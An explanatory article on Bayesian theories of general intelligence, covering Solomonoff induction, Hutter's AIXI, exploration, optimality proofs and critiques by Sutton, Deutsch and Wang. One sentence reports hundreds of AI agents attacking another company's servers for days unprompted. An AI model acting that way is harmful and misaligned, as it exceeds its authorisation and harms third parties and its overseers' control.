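# Bayesian approaches to general intelligence and the pursuit of goals

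## Bayesian learning, goals and the loop between agent and world

Bayesian inference is a method for revising degrees of belief using evidence. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a weight for each, makes an observation, and shifts weight towards the hypotheses under which that observation was likely. The method goes back to Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff extended it to cover every pattern that a computer program can generate, which gave a general theory of prediction. From 2000 onwards the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing actions. Researchers disagree about whether the combination amounts to general intelligence. Much of the disagreement concerns goals, because a system may be excellent at predicting what will happen next and still be poor at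 achieving them.

### Bayes' rule with two programs

Suppose a source prints 1s and 0s, one at a time, and a learner tries to predict the next symbol. The learner considers two programs that might be producing the sequence. One prints 1 forever and is 3 bits (binary digits) long. The other prints five 1s and then 0s forever, and is 10 bits long. Before any symbol appears, the learner gives each program a weight of 1, halved once for every bit of its length, so the first gets 1/8 and the second gets 1/1024. These starting weights are the prior.

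Bayes' rule fixes how the weights change. For a hypothesis H and data x,

P(H | x) = P(x | H) × P(H) / P(x)

P(H) is the prior weight of the hypothesis, and P(x | H) is the probability of the data under that hypothesis. P(x) is the sum of P(x | H) × P(H) over all the hypotheses being considered. Dividing P(x | H) × P(H) by P(x) gives the posterior, P(H | x), and makes the new weights add up to one.

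The learner now sees five 1s. Both programs gave that run a probability of 1, so the odds between them stay at 1/8 to 1/1024, or 128 to 1, and their posterior weights are 128/129 and 1/129. To predict the sixth symbol, the learner averages the two programs' predictions by these weights, which gives another 1 a probability of 128/129, a little over 99 percent. If a 0 comes instead, the weight of "always 1" falls to zero, because it gave that symbol a probability of zero, and the longer program has all the weight from then on.

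The learner predicted with a weighted average of the programs, called the mixture, and never had to bet on a single one. This protects it from large losses. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, measures the protection with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what actually happened. On any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a given hypothesis by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight. For the longer program, this limit is ten bits, however long the sequence runs. The mixture's log loss at the sixth symbol uses up about seven of them.

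A Bayesian learner can never come to believe a hypothesis that starts with zero probability, because updating multiplies that probability by some factor and the result is still zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) shows that a reasonable-looking prior can rule out a hypothesis this way by accident. Someone who knows nothing about ravens might spread belief evenly over every possible proportion of black ones. Any exact proportion, including 100 percent, then has probability zero, so even after seeing a million black ravens the learner is still certain that not all ravens are black.

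### A prior over everything a computer can compute

Solomonoff's remedy was to give some weight to every hypothesis that a computer can represent, and more to the simpler ones. His theory measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is now the standard measure. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program) print x. A thousand 9s have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them, while a thousand random digits have high complexity because the shortest program has to contain the digits themselves. The complexity of a source that behaves randomly, such as a biased coin, is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

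The universal prior gives a hypothesis of complexity K the weight 2^(−K). The weight halves with each extra bit, as does the probability of producing a particular program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. A particular ten-bit program, for example, comes up with probability 1/1024. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, start from a closely related form, in which the probability of a string is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with that string. Strings produced by many short programs are therefore more likely. The two forms agree up to a constant factor. Troiani and Murfet also prove that, for a broad class of ordinary Bayesian models, using the universal mixture in place of the model takes at most a constant number of extra bits, whatever the data.

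How well does such a predictor do? Solomonoff proved the central result in 1978. Let the source be any computable one, with complexity K. At each step, take the probability that the universal mixture gives to a 1, subtract the true probability, and square the difference. Add these squares over the whole infinite sequence. In the version that *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) presents, the expected total is at most

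K × (ln 2)/2

For a source of 100 bits, the bound is about 35. Because the total over infinitely many steps is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. An error of one half in the mixture's probability adds a quarter to the total, so the learner can expect at most about 139 errors of that size or larger. When the source is deterministic, a learner that always bets on the likelier symbol guesses wrong only at such steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the corresponding bound for deterministic sequences, where the number of wrong guesses never exceeds about 1.4 times the length of a program that generates the sequence. The choice of universal computer affects program length and shifts this bound only by a constant, but it can matter much more once the learner has to act.

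The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. For example, if a source prints a million 1s and then changes, the learner will wrongly predict another 1 with near certainty. The result also assumes that the source is computable. Every process in nature may be computable, but Sterkenburg regards that as a stance that is hard to evaluate.

Because the predictor is so general, no computer can run it exactly. The reason goes back to an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can run that predictor at every step and then print a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The second program's output is a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. A predictor that learns every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable. Computers can approximate Solomonoff's mixture,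 and the approximations eventually converge, but Sterkenburg points out that a later approximation to one of its predictions may be less accurate than an earlier one.

### From watching to acting

Unlike the learner described so far, which only observes, an agent also takes actions that affect what it observes next. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) sets out the usual formal picture. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment, meaning whatever receives the action, returns an observation and a reward. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the agent's goal is being met. In a game of noughts and crosses, the action is a move, the observation is the board after the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that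 maps every possible history to an action, or to probabilities over actions.

Policies differ in when they bring rewards as well as in how much, so comparing them requires some exchange rate between now and later. Discounting supplies it. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from step t onwards is

(1 − γ) × (r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …)

where r_t is the reward at step t, and the factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one, and everything more than 459 steps away can contribute less than 1 percent of the largest possible return. The choice of γ thus settles how far ahead the agent has reason to look. The value of a policy, in a given environment and after a given history, is the return that the agent can expect if it follows that policy from then on.

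Bayes' rule carries over to this setting with little change. Each hypothesis is now an environment, which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history and action. The agent's choices are not evidence for one environment over another, because its policy gives them the same probability whichever environment is real, and that probability cancels out of Bayes' rule. But the choices do determine which evidence the agent receives. An agent that never opens a door does not observe the room behind it. Solomonoff's bound applies only to the sequence the learner actually sees, so it does not guarantee that the agent's predictions about the room would be accurate.

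An agent's predictions, even if perfect, do not determine which action it chooses. Suppose two agents face the same two levers, and both believe that the left lever turns on a lamp with probability 0.9 and the right lever with probability 0.2. The first agent receives a reward of 1 when the lamp is on, so it pulls the left lever, where its expected reward is 0.9 rather than 0.2. The second receives a reward of 1 when the lamp is off, so it pulls the right lever, where its expected reward is 0.8 rather than 0.1. Their beliefs are identical, and further evidence about the levers or the lamp would not make them choose the same action.

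The goal matters in less contrived cases too, including how bad it makes each outcome as well as which outcomes it favors. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a patient whose test indicates a 10 percent chance of cancer. On a scale from 0 to 1, missing a real cancer is a loss of 1, and treating or further testing a healthy patient is a loss of 0.01. Acting as though the patient had cancer then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, against 0.1 for doing nothing, so the doctor should act even though the patient probably doesn't have cancer. If the loss from needless treatment were 0.2 instead, the expected loss from acting would be 0.18, and the doctor should wait, although the chance of cancer is still 10 percent.

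### What it means to pursue goals flexibly

Computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed dozens of definitions of intelligence and found that most concern success at something in circumstances that nobody could fully anticipate. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they summarized intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Some of the definitions they collected in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) are narrower and also require an agent to use limited time and resources well. Legg and Hutter reject that requirement as "either superfluous, or wrong". Their definition therefore allows an uncomputable agent to score very well, while the narrower definitions rule such an agent out.

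Flexible goal pursuit is a somewhat more demanding notion. It means reaching goals, including new or unstated ones, in unfamiliar situations and over long periods without step-by-step instruction. In the formal loop, the agent receives a reward at every step that signals how well it is doing. Someone looking after a friend's house for a month gets no such signal. A good house-sitter still deals with the freezer when the power fails, even if the friend mentioned only the plants.

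The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* defines agency as the ability to pursue goals autonomously over extended periods, and gives the example of a mouse that raids a pantry day after day. The mouse is autonomous because nobody tells it when to set out, which route to try or when to give up on a blocked hole. Autonomy is separate from breadth. A thermostat runs for years without instruction, but it has one goal and deals with one kind of situation. A translation program can handle almost any text but does nothing until somebody supplies one. The mouse also did not choose to be hungry, so autonomy does not require an agent to invent its own goal.

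### Four views and where they part

Some think that agency is the hard part, and that better inference alone will not produce what the mouse does. Hutter holds that Bayesian learning and planning together already define the ideal agent, which he named AIXI. His *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes a path to it from induction through prediction and decision to action. Others think that acting reduces to prediction, so an agent need only forecast its own actions or their results. Kim and Lee's agent, for example, predicts the return from each available action and usually takes the one with the highest forecast, without simulating the environment. A fourth group would separate prediction from action, with one system forecasting and another system or a person deciding.

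These views conflict on five points. The first is whether an agent that acts optimally under its own prior will act well, since the prior may be bad. The second is whether a finite agent that is part of the world it is trying to predict can reason this way even approximately. The third is how far better prediction leads to better action. The fourth is where a Bayesian agent's goals come from, since Bayes' rule revises beliefs but not goals. The fifth is empirical and concerns how well current AI agents do when nobody has told them the goal.

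## The view that goal pursuit is the hard part and inference does not supply it

The case for treating goal pursuit as the central problem of AI starts with animals. *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, the essay with the mouse that raids a pantry, appeared in The Transmitter in early 2025. Its author is probably Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. He had discussed the same theme, how animals coordinate many objectives at once, in an interview that Podcast Addict (2024) lists for November 2024.

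Purposeful behavior is old and common. The roundworm *C. elegans* follows chemical gradients, fruit flies court mates and mice forage for food. The worm has only 302 neurons, so pursuing a simple goal cannot take much reasoning. Yet such abilities have been hard to build into machines. The essay quotes the computer scientist Hans Moravec, who observed almost 40 years earlier that it is comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. On this account, people underrate agency because hundreds of millions of years of evolution have made it look effortless.

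Researchers had underrated vision in the same way. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the early visual cortex contains "simple" cells, which respond to edges at a particular angle, and "complex" cells, which combine information over a wider area. Computer scientists then divided vision into subtasks, such as detecting edges and recovering shape from shading, and hoped to combine the solutions into a machine that could see. For decades their programs failed when the lighting changed or one object hid part of another. The essay's author expects similar disappointment for anyone who hopes to produce an agent by joining modules for perception, planning and action. Neuroscientists have mapped circuits for fighting and for mating, but those maps do not explain how an animal that is both hungry and frightened decides what to do next. The author therefore thinks the greatest challenge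 may be to understand how "multiple competing objective functions work together", where an objective function is a measure of success that a system acts to increase.

The comparison with vision also suggests that agency might be achieved through training. Computer vision eventually succeeded by training large networks on huge numbers of images, without a full theory of the visual cortex. Not all neuroscientists accept that objectives compete. Amitai Shenhav, in Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), holds that there is most likely only one objective function and that the brain may not represent goals explicitly. Some biologists doubt that "agency" explains anything. *Biological agency*, a paper in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, attributes the same behavior to feedback mechanisms that evolved through natural selection.

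The essay's remarks about AI became outdated in 2026. Its author did not trust an agent built on a large language model (a network trained to predict text) even to submit a grant proposal through a government website. By August 2026, such agents were spreading rapidly through science, according to The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs* (2026). In October, Zador's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), also in The Transmitter, described hundreds of agents that kept attacking another company's servers for days without anyone prompting them. Zador is concerned there with what agents want, and he proposes that a few durable wants should govern a much larger cognitive system, as hunger does in an animal.

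### Three claims against inference

Skeptics about Bayesian inference often conflate three claims. The first is that inference does not supply goals, because Bayes' rule revises only beliefs. The second is that inference cannot produce new hypotheses, because updating only shifts probability among those the learner already has. The third is that inference requires more computation than any real animal or machine can carry out.

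These claims require different fixes. Someone who objects only to the lack of goals can add a reward and keep the learner. A learner that cannot invent needs a wider prior or some other source of ideas, and one that needs too much computation needs approximations. The claims also rest on different evidence. The worm shows that a creature can pursue food without computationally demanding inference, but it isn't evidence about invention, because worms don't devise new theories.

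### Sutton's argument from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "For me, having a goal is the essence of intelligence" (*Richard Sutton*, 2025). Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, predicting the next token, or fragment of text. Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." The model's prediction has no effect on which token actually comes next. He also argued that text gives a model no standard for what it ought to say, only examples of what people said in some situation for it to imitate. An agent with a reward can try something and find out whether it was right.

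Sutton's own agent lives in one unbroken stream of sensations, actions and rewards. Everything it knows is a claim about that stream, such as what will follow a certain action, so it can keep testing its knowledge for as long as it runs. Rewards may be years apart, as they are for someone founding a company. The agent therefore learns a value function, V, which estimates the discounted total of the rewards still to come. Temporal-difference learning, one of the techniques for which Sutton is known, corrects this estimate at every step. When the agent passes from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the error is

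r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

and the agent shifts V(s) by a fraction of that amount. Suppose a chess player puts the chance of winning at 0.5, captures a bishop, and now puts it at 0.7. With no immediate reward and no discounting, the error is +0.2. The rise reinforces the capture at once, although the game may have hours to run.

Most of this argument applies to text predictors but not to Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent predicts the results of its own actions and changes its weights when a result is unexpected. Sutton says language models lack this kind of surprise. His own design also has a predictive part, a transition model of what each action leads to, which the agent learns from all its sensations and not from reward alone. He calls the reward function "arbitrary" because it might be winning for a chess player or nuts for a squirrel. As in Hutter's agent, something outside the learning process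 has to set it.

Among language models, the argument applies most strongly to those that have learned only from text. Patel pointed out that developers had later rewarded models for solving hard mathematics problems, and that these models seemed to have the goal of getting the answers right. Sutton granted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he regards mathematics as a special case, closer to computation than to learning what happens in the physical world.

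Sutton also objects that language models do not learn from what happens to them after training. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a response on the forum LessWrong, includes the reply that a whole system can learn continually even if the model inside it stays fixed. A model that writes notes and rereads them later would be one example. Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually, partly because they think the world is too complex for any agent to master in advance. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models make up roughly a quarter of intelligence.

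Other skeptics doubt that a reward from outside is enough. *AGI Needs Hunger*, a position paper, describes current AI systems as good planners that remain "fundamentally unmotivated", and proposes giving them an internal need for energy. The philosopher Johannes Jaeger, in Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, thinks organisms differ from AI in their ability to judge which problems are worth solving. Both objections apply equally to Sutton's agent and Hutter's. But a goal can come from outside an agent and still be its own, as the mouse's hunger came from evolution.

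### Deutsch on new explanations and new values

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, disagrees with Sutton about which part of intelligence is hard. Sutton thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be close to understanding human intelligence, whereas Deutsch thinks that even apes lack the ability that matters, which is creating new explanations. He made this case in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create knowledge by conjecture and criticism, which means making guesses and then looking for what is wrong with them. He considers it futile to think of a general intelligence as a machine that turns "experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas", which is close to a description of Sutton's agent.

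Deutsch objects that Bayes' rule has no step at which a new guess could enter. Deutsch (2019) applies this to working out the purpose of someone else's action. He says that updating can only adjust existing guesses or choose among them. Suppose a child watches a neighbor tapping along a wall and can think of two reasons, making music and killing insects. However long the tapping lasts, adjusting the probabilities of those two will never give the child the idea that the neighbor is looking for a place to hang a shelf.

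*Creative Blocks* extends the complaint to values. In its account of the Bayesian picture, experience strengthens the values it rewards and extinguishes those it punishes. But people can do something else, such as conclude that obeying one of their inborn instincts would be wrong.

One of his examples is the calendar. He had seen years beginning with 19 thousands of times, yet he was not surprised when the first two digits changed to 20. A learner that saw only those two digits would have been badly wrong that day, but one that saw the whole date could have used a program that counts. That program would have gained weight each time the year changed and would have predicted 2000 after 1999. The example is an objection to learning from too little data, and a Bayesian can agree with it.

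Deutsch also has a formal argument. In Mindscape's *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, he discusses his work on a theorem that Popper and David Miller published in 1983. Roll a fair die, and let H be "it shows six" and E be "it shows an even number". Learning E raises the probability of H from 1/6 to 1/3. Popper and Miller divide H into two statements that together are equivalent to it. One is "H or E", which follows from the evidence. The other is "H or not E", here "six or odd", which they take to be the part of H that goes beyond the evidence. Its probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3. In general, it changes by

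−(1 − P(H | E)) × (1 − P(E))

which is never positive. They concluded that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that reaches past it. The algebra is correct, but a Bayesian can deny that "six or odd" is what "six" adds to "even". Someone deciding whether to bet on a six needs the probability of a six, and that has doubled.

### Containing a hypothesis and finding it

The first Bayesian answer to the claim about invention is that a universal prior leaves nothing to invent. It gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, so any explanation that a computer can represent is in the prior before the first observation. Solomonoff's predictor updates all of these hypotheses at once instead of searching through them one by one, and weight collects on the programs that predict well. It therefore needs no separate step to find a hypothesis that the prior contains. The extra log loss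 from not knowing the best program in advance is small, at most 100 bits if that program is 100 bits long.

A real machine has to try programs out, which takes an enormous amount of computation. There are 2^100 strings of exactly 100 bits, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to test them all, and 100 bits is only enough to store a dozen characters of text. Every further bit doubles the time. Some of the programs also run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Bayes' rule determines the weight of each program the machine has tested, but not which program to test next.

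Generating programs at random would eventually produce the right one, but it would take 40,000 years for a dozen characters, so anyone who offers this as a reply to Deutsch concedes most of his point. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of his essay, *Creative blocks*, gives a better reply, that creativity is a search that becomes more efficient with experience of similar problems. The commenter adds that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out any shortcut, but that theorem treats all possible problems as equally likely. A search can do much better when the problems have something in common.

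A learned sense of where to look is compatible with Bayesian inference, since it works as a prior over hypotheses. But evolution, culture or earlier training has to supply that prior, and some procedure has to use it to produce candidates. For a universal learner, then, the claim that inference cannot invent hypotheses becomes the claim that inference requires too much computation. Part of Deutsch's objection still applies, because he wants explanations, and a program may predict a sequence perfectly without explaining it. The universal prior also covers environments but not goals, so it does not address his complaint about values.

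### Wang on revising beliefs

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, starts from the assumption that a system has insufficient knowledge and resources, which he calls "crucial for AI" in *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*. Such a system cannot keep every observation it has made, so it relies on beliefs whose grounds it has partly lost, and it sometimes has to correct them. In *The limitation of Bayesianism* (2004), Wang argues that a single probability for each belief is not enough to make those corrections.

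Wang distinguishes two kinds of condition. In P(A | C), the condition C is explicit. The background knowledge used to choose the whole distribution is an implicit condition. Bayes' theorem can add an explicit condition, but it cannot retract background knowledge that turns out to be mistaken. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, which Wang presented in 1993, explains that this is because different background knowledge can lead to the same distribution, and the distribution does not show which was used.

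The same gap appears when a system has to combine two opinions, because the probabilities alone do not determine the right answer. Suppose a bridge starts with a 50 percent chance of being safe, and two advisers each put the chance at 80 percent. If they inspected it independently, each opinion multiplies the odds by 4, which makes them 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. If both relied only on the same reliable report, the figure should stay at 80 percent.

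NARS, Wang's reasoning system, gives each belief its own body of evidence and two numbers. The first number measures how far the evidence favors the belief. The second depends on the amount of evidence and measures how stable the first is likely to be. As a result, the beliefs no longer fit into one consistent probability distribution. Wang accepted this in an exchange with Clément Michaud in *Attempt to overcome difficulties with implicit knowledge in Bayesian updates?* (2025), writing that he saw no alternative.

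Bayesians can reply that they too keep more than one number. Someone unsure whether a coin is fair can spread belief over all its possible biases, and that spread is wide after two tosses and narrow after two thousand, even if the estimated chance of heads is one half both times. Bayesians can give a more complete reply by pointing to Solomonoff's learner, which starts with no knowledge of any particular subject. Whatever it learns comes in as explicit data, so the only background left to question is the choice of universal computer. But to do this it has to remember its entire history and weigh every program against it, which is impossible for the kind of system Wang has in mind.

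## The view that Bayesian learning plus planning gives the ideal agent

Marcus Hutter sets aside the limits of real machines, which Wang builds his theory around, and asks what an agent would do if it could compute anything. He regards practical methods as approximations to the answer. When an agent knows the odds, as in blackjack, sequential decision theory already identifies the best play. Hutter's agent, AIXI, plans with Solomonoff's mixture in place of the known odds. Hutter calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, with the quotation marks, because it is a definition that no computer can run exactly.

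### The formula, piece by piece

In cycle k of a life that lasts m cycles, AIXI takes an action a_k and receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k. Hutter's simplest version fits the choice of action into one line:

a_k = arg max(a_k) Σ(o_k, r_k) … max(a_m) Σ(o_m, r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The parentheses show what each maximum or sum ranges over, and "arg max" picks the action that makes the rest of the line largest. The line is easiest to read from the right.

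The last sum is the mixture. Each q is a program representing one possible environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Given the actions a_1 to a_m, the program prints the observations and rewards that would follow. The sum includes every program whose output matches both the past and the future that AIXI is considering. Hutter credits Epicurus with the rule of keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and William of Ockham with the preference for short ones.

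The formula has the same effect as Bayes' rule, although the rule does not appear in it, because programs that contradict the past drop out of the sum. Dividing by the total weight of the remaining programs would turn their weights into posterior probabilities, but it would divide every action's score by the same number and so leave the choice unchanged. The mixture also covers noise, even though each program is deterministic, because an environment that tosses coins behaves like a mixture of deterministic environments, each with its own fixed sequence of tosses.

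The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The formula to its left alternates between maximums and sums. AIXI takes the maximum over its actions because it can choose the best one, and it uses the sums to average over what it might observe, which it does not control. A chess program alternates in a similar way, but it assumes the opponent's best reply instead of taking an average. The operations are in chronological order because AIXI will have seen o_k and r_k before it has to choose its next action, so it can plan a different response to each thing it might observe.

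With discounting, the same idea needs no fixed lifespan. Write V*(h) for the best value attainable in the mixture after history h, and ξ(o, r | h, a) for the probability that the mixture gives to the next observation and reward. Then

V*(h) = max(a) Σ(o, r) ξ(o, r | h, a) × [(1 − γ) r + γ V*(h, a, o, r)]

and AIXI takes an action that attains the maximum. The mixture is itself an environment, in the sense that it gives a probability to every observation and reward. Kim and Lee can therefore define AIXI in a few words, as the optimal policy in the mixture environment.

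The formula does not determine how far ahead the agent should look. Legg and Hutter compare two agents in *Universal Intelligence*. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, and the explorer overtakes it only after 640 cycles. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 plans about 20 cycles ahead, so it would have little reason to explore for that long. Any fixed horizon is too short for some task. One remedy is to weight the reward in cycle k by 1/k², which makes the agent look about as many cycles ahead as it has already completed. Some of the guarantees for Bayesian agents also depend on the choice of discount.

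### Exploration without a bonus

An agent that always takes the action that looks best may miss a better one it has never tried. Designers of learning agents often deal with this by adding random actions or by rewarding the agent for unfamiliar observations. AIXI uses neither method, but it will give up reward now to learn something it can use later.

Suppose an agent has m pulls to divide between two arms of a slot machine. It knows that arm A always pays 0.6. Arm B either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the agent considers these possibilities equally likely. If the agent has only one pull, arm A is better, because its expected reward is 0.6 and arm B's is 0.5.

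With two pulls, an agent that had to fix both in advance would still choose A twice, for a total of 1.2. Pulling each arm once would bring 1.1 on average, and pulling B twice 1. But an agent that pulls B first and then reacts to the result can expect 1.3. The first pull is worth 0.5 on average. If B pays 1, the agent stays with it, and if B pays 0, it switches to A, so the second pull is worth the average of 1 and 0.6, which is 0.8. Alternating maxima and sums produces this plan because it maximizes over the second action separately for each result of the first.

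The same reasoning holds for any number of pulls. Trying B first is worth

0.5 + 0.8 × (m − 1) = 0.8m − 0.3

against 0.6m for staying with A. Testing B pays from m = 2 onwards, and with ten pulls it is worth 7.7 against 6. In the discounted version, trying B first has a value of 0.5 + 0.3γ, so it pays whenever γ is above one third.

Information is valuable to the agent only because a later choice might depend on it. Suppose a further arm, C, gives no reward and displays a fresh random number at each pull. An agent with a bonus for unfamiliar observations might pull C forever, but AIXI would have no reason to pull C once it expected the numbers to be random and useless. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same contrast and adds that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

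How much AIXI explores depends on its prior. With ten pulls, testing B is worthwhile only if the agent thinks there is at least a 13 percent chance that B pays 1. An agent that starts with a lower estimate never pulls B, so it never gets the evidence that would correct that estimate.

### Four senses of "optimal"

Statements that AIXI is optimal can mean several things, and the proofs behind them require different conditions. Four notions matter most:

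- A policy is **Bayes-optimal** if no other policy has a higher expected value when environments are averaged by the agent's prior.
- A policy is **Pareto-optimal** if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of a class and better in at least one.
- A policy is **self-optimizing** if its average reward per cycle approaches the best possible average in every environment of a class as its lifespan grows.
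- A policy has **strong asymptotic optimality** if, in every environment of a class, its value eventually matches the best value attainable from the history it has reached.

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition. Genewein and colleagues describe this as the claim that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. AIXI does not necessarily earn the most in a particular environment. For example, an agent made for chess will beat it at chess, at least early on.

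Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Since every environment has a positive weight, such a policy would have a higher weighted average performance across environments than the Bayes-optimal policy, which by definition has the highest. The proof needs no condition on the class of environments.

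Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments, so AIXI's Pareto optimality does not distinguish it from other policies. Even an agent that never does anything is Pareto-optimal. Any rival that behaves differently must act at some point, and some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does nothing at that point and 0 forever to one that acts. The rival does worse there, so it cannot be at least as good as the idle agent in every environment.

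Hutter also proved a stricter version that accounts for the weights. If a rival gives up a little value in one environment, the most it can gain in another is that loss multiplied by the first environment's weight divided by the second's. Under the universal prior, a loss of 0.01 in a 10-bit environment could allow a gain of up to 0.08 in a 13-bit one, but only about 0.0003 in a 5-bit one. An idle agent does not generally pass this test. However, the test is another form of Bayes-optimality, so it also depends on the prior.

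Self-optimization concerns how well an agent does in its actual environment. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too. A policy's shortfall is the gap between its value and the best possible value. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest weighted total of shortfalls over the class, so its shortfall in the true environment, multiplied by that environment's weight, cannot exceed any rival's weighted total. If a rival's average shortfall shrinks to zero in every environment in the class, the Bayes-optimal policy's does too. A low weight weakens this guarantee but does not remove it. If the true environment has a weight of one in a thousand, the bound is a thousand times the rival's weighted total.

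This theorem is useful only if the class contains at least one self-optimizing policy. Hutter shows that one exists for ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the chances of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. It is ergodic if some policy keeps returning to every state forever, which means that no mistake is permanent. A simple policy for such environments acts at random for a while, estimates the odds and then follows the best plan for those estimates. In a life of a million cycles, it might spend 10,000, or 1 percent, on random actions, which would leave its estimates off by on the order of 1 percent. For a finite class, Hutter's bound on the average shortfall falls with the cube root of the lifespan, so a life a thousand times longer makes the bound ten times smaller.

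The class of all computable environments contains traps, and no policy is self-optimizing for it. For example, an agent may face two doors that look the same. In one environment the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever, and in another the rewards are swapped. No policy can come close to the best average reward in both. Short programs can describe both environments, so AIXI's prior includes them and Hutter's theorem does not apply to AIXI. The theorem covers a Bayesian agent whose prior contains only a suitable class of environments. Legg and Hutter overstated AIXI's abilities in 2007 when they wrote that it converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent could. Leike and Hutter later proved that with some choices of universal computer, AIXI can get stuck on the worse arm of a slot machine.

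Strong asymptotic optimality allows for traps by comparing the agent only with the best that any policy could still do, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal. AIXI still does not meet this standard in the class of all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, credit Laurent Orseau with the proof, which shows that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They also prove that, for any computable discount, no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal, because a better option may always require a longer run of unrewarding actions than the policy will still try.

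Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed an agent with a partly random policy that succeeds in all computable environments, provided that the agent does not become ever more farsighted. It maximizes expected reward most of the time, but with some probability it takes actions that it expects to be informative. This extra exploration makes the agent asymptotically optimal, but also means that it is no longer AIXI.

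Leike and Hutter point to a narrower class, ergodic Markov decision processes, in which a Bayes-optimal agent has the strong property if its horizon grows without limit. The 1/k² discount meets that condition, unlike the usual fixed γ. AIXI itself is guaranteed, with probability 1, to learn to predict the value of the policy it is following, but not necessarily the value of actions it doesn't take.

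### Success in many environments as the definition of intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their verbal definition of intelligence into a number. For a policy π, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over computable environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in μ. To avoid choosing a discount rate, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

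The formula has no separate term for goals because the environment supplies the reward. For example, one program may describe a chess game that rewards winning, while another describes the same game but rewards losing. A sum over all computable environments therefore covers a vast range of goals. To score well, an agent has to learn from its rewards what the goal is in each environment and then pursue it. Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence without a goal would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. They agree with Sutton on this, although he works towards a very different kind of agent.

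The weights are necessary because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter take the weights from the universal prior, which strongly favors breadth. A specialist that earns the maximum in one 20-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores about one millionth, a tenth of what a generalist gets from earning 0.01 in a single 10-bit environment. Legg and Hutter therefore expect a very low score for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess. They rank it below a simple program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because such a program finds some regularity in almost any environment.

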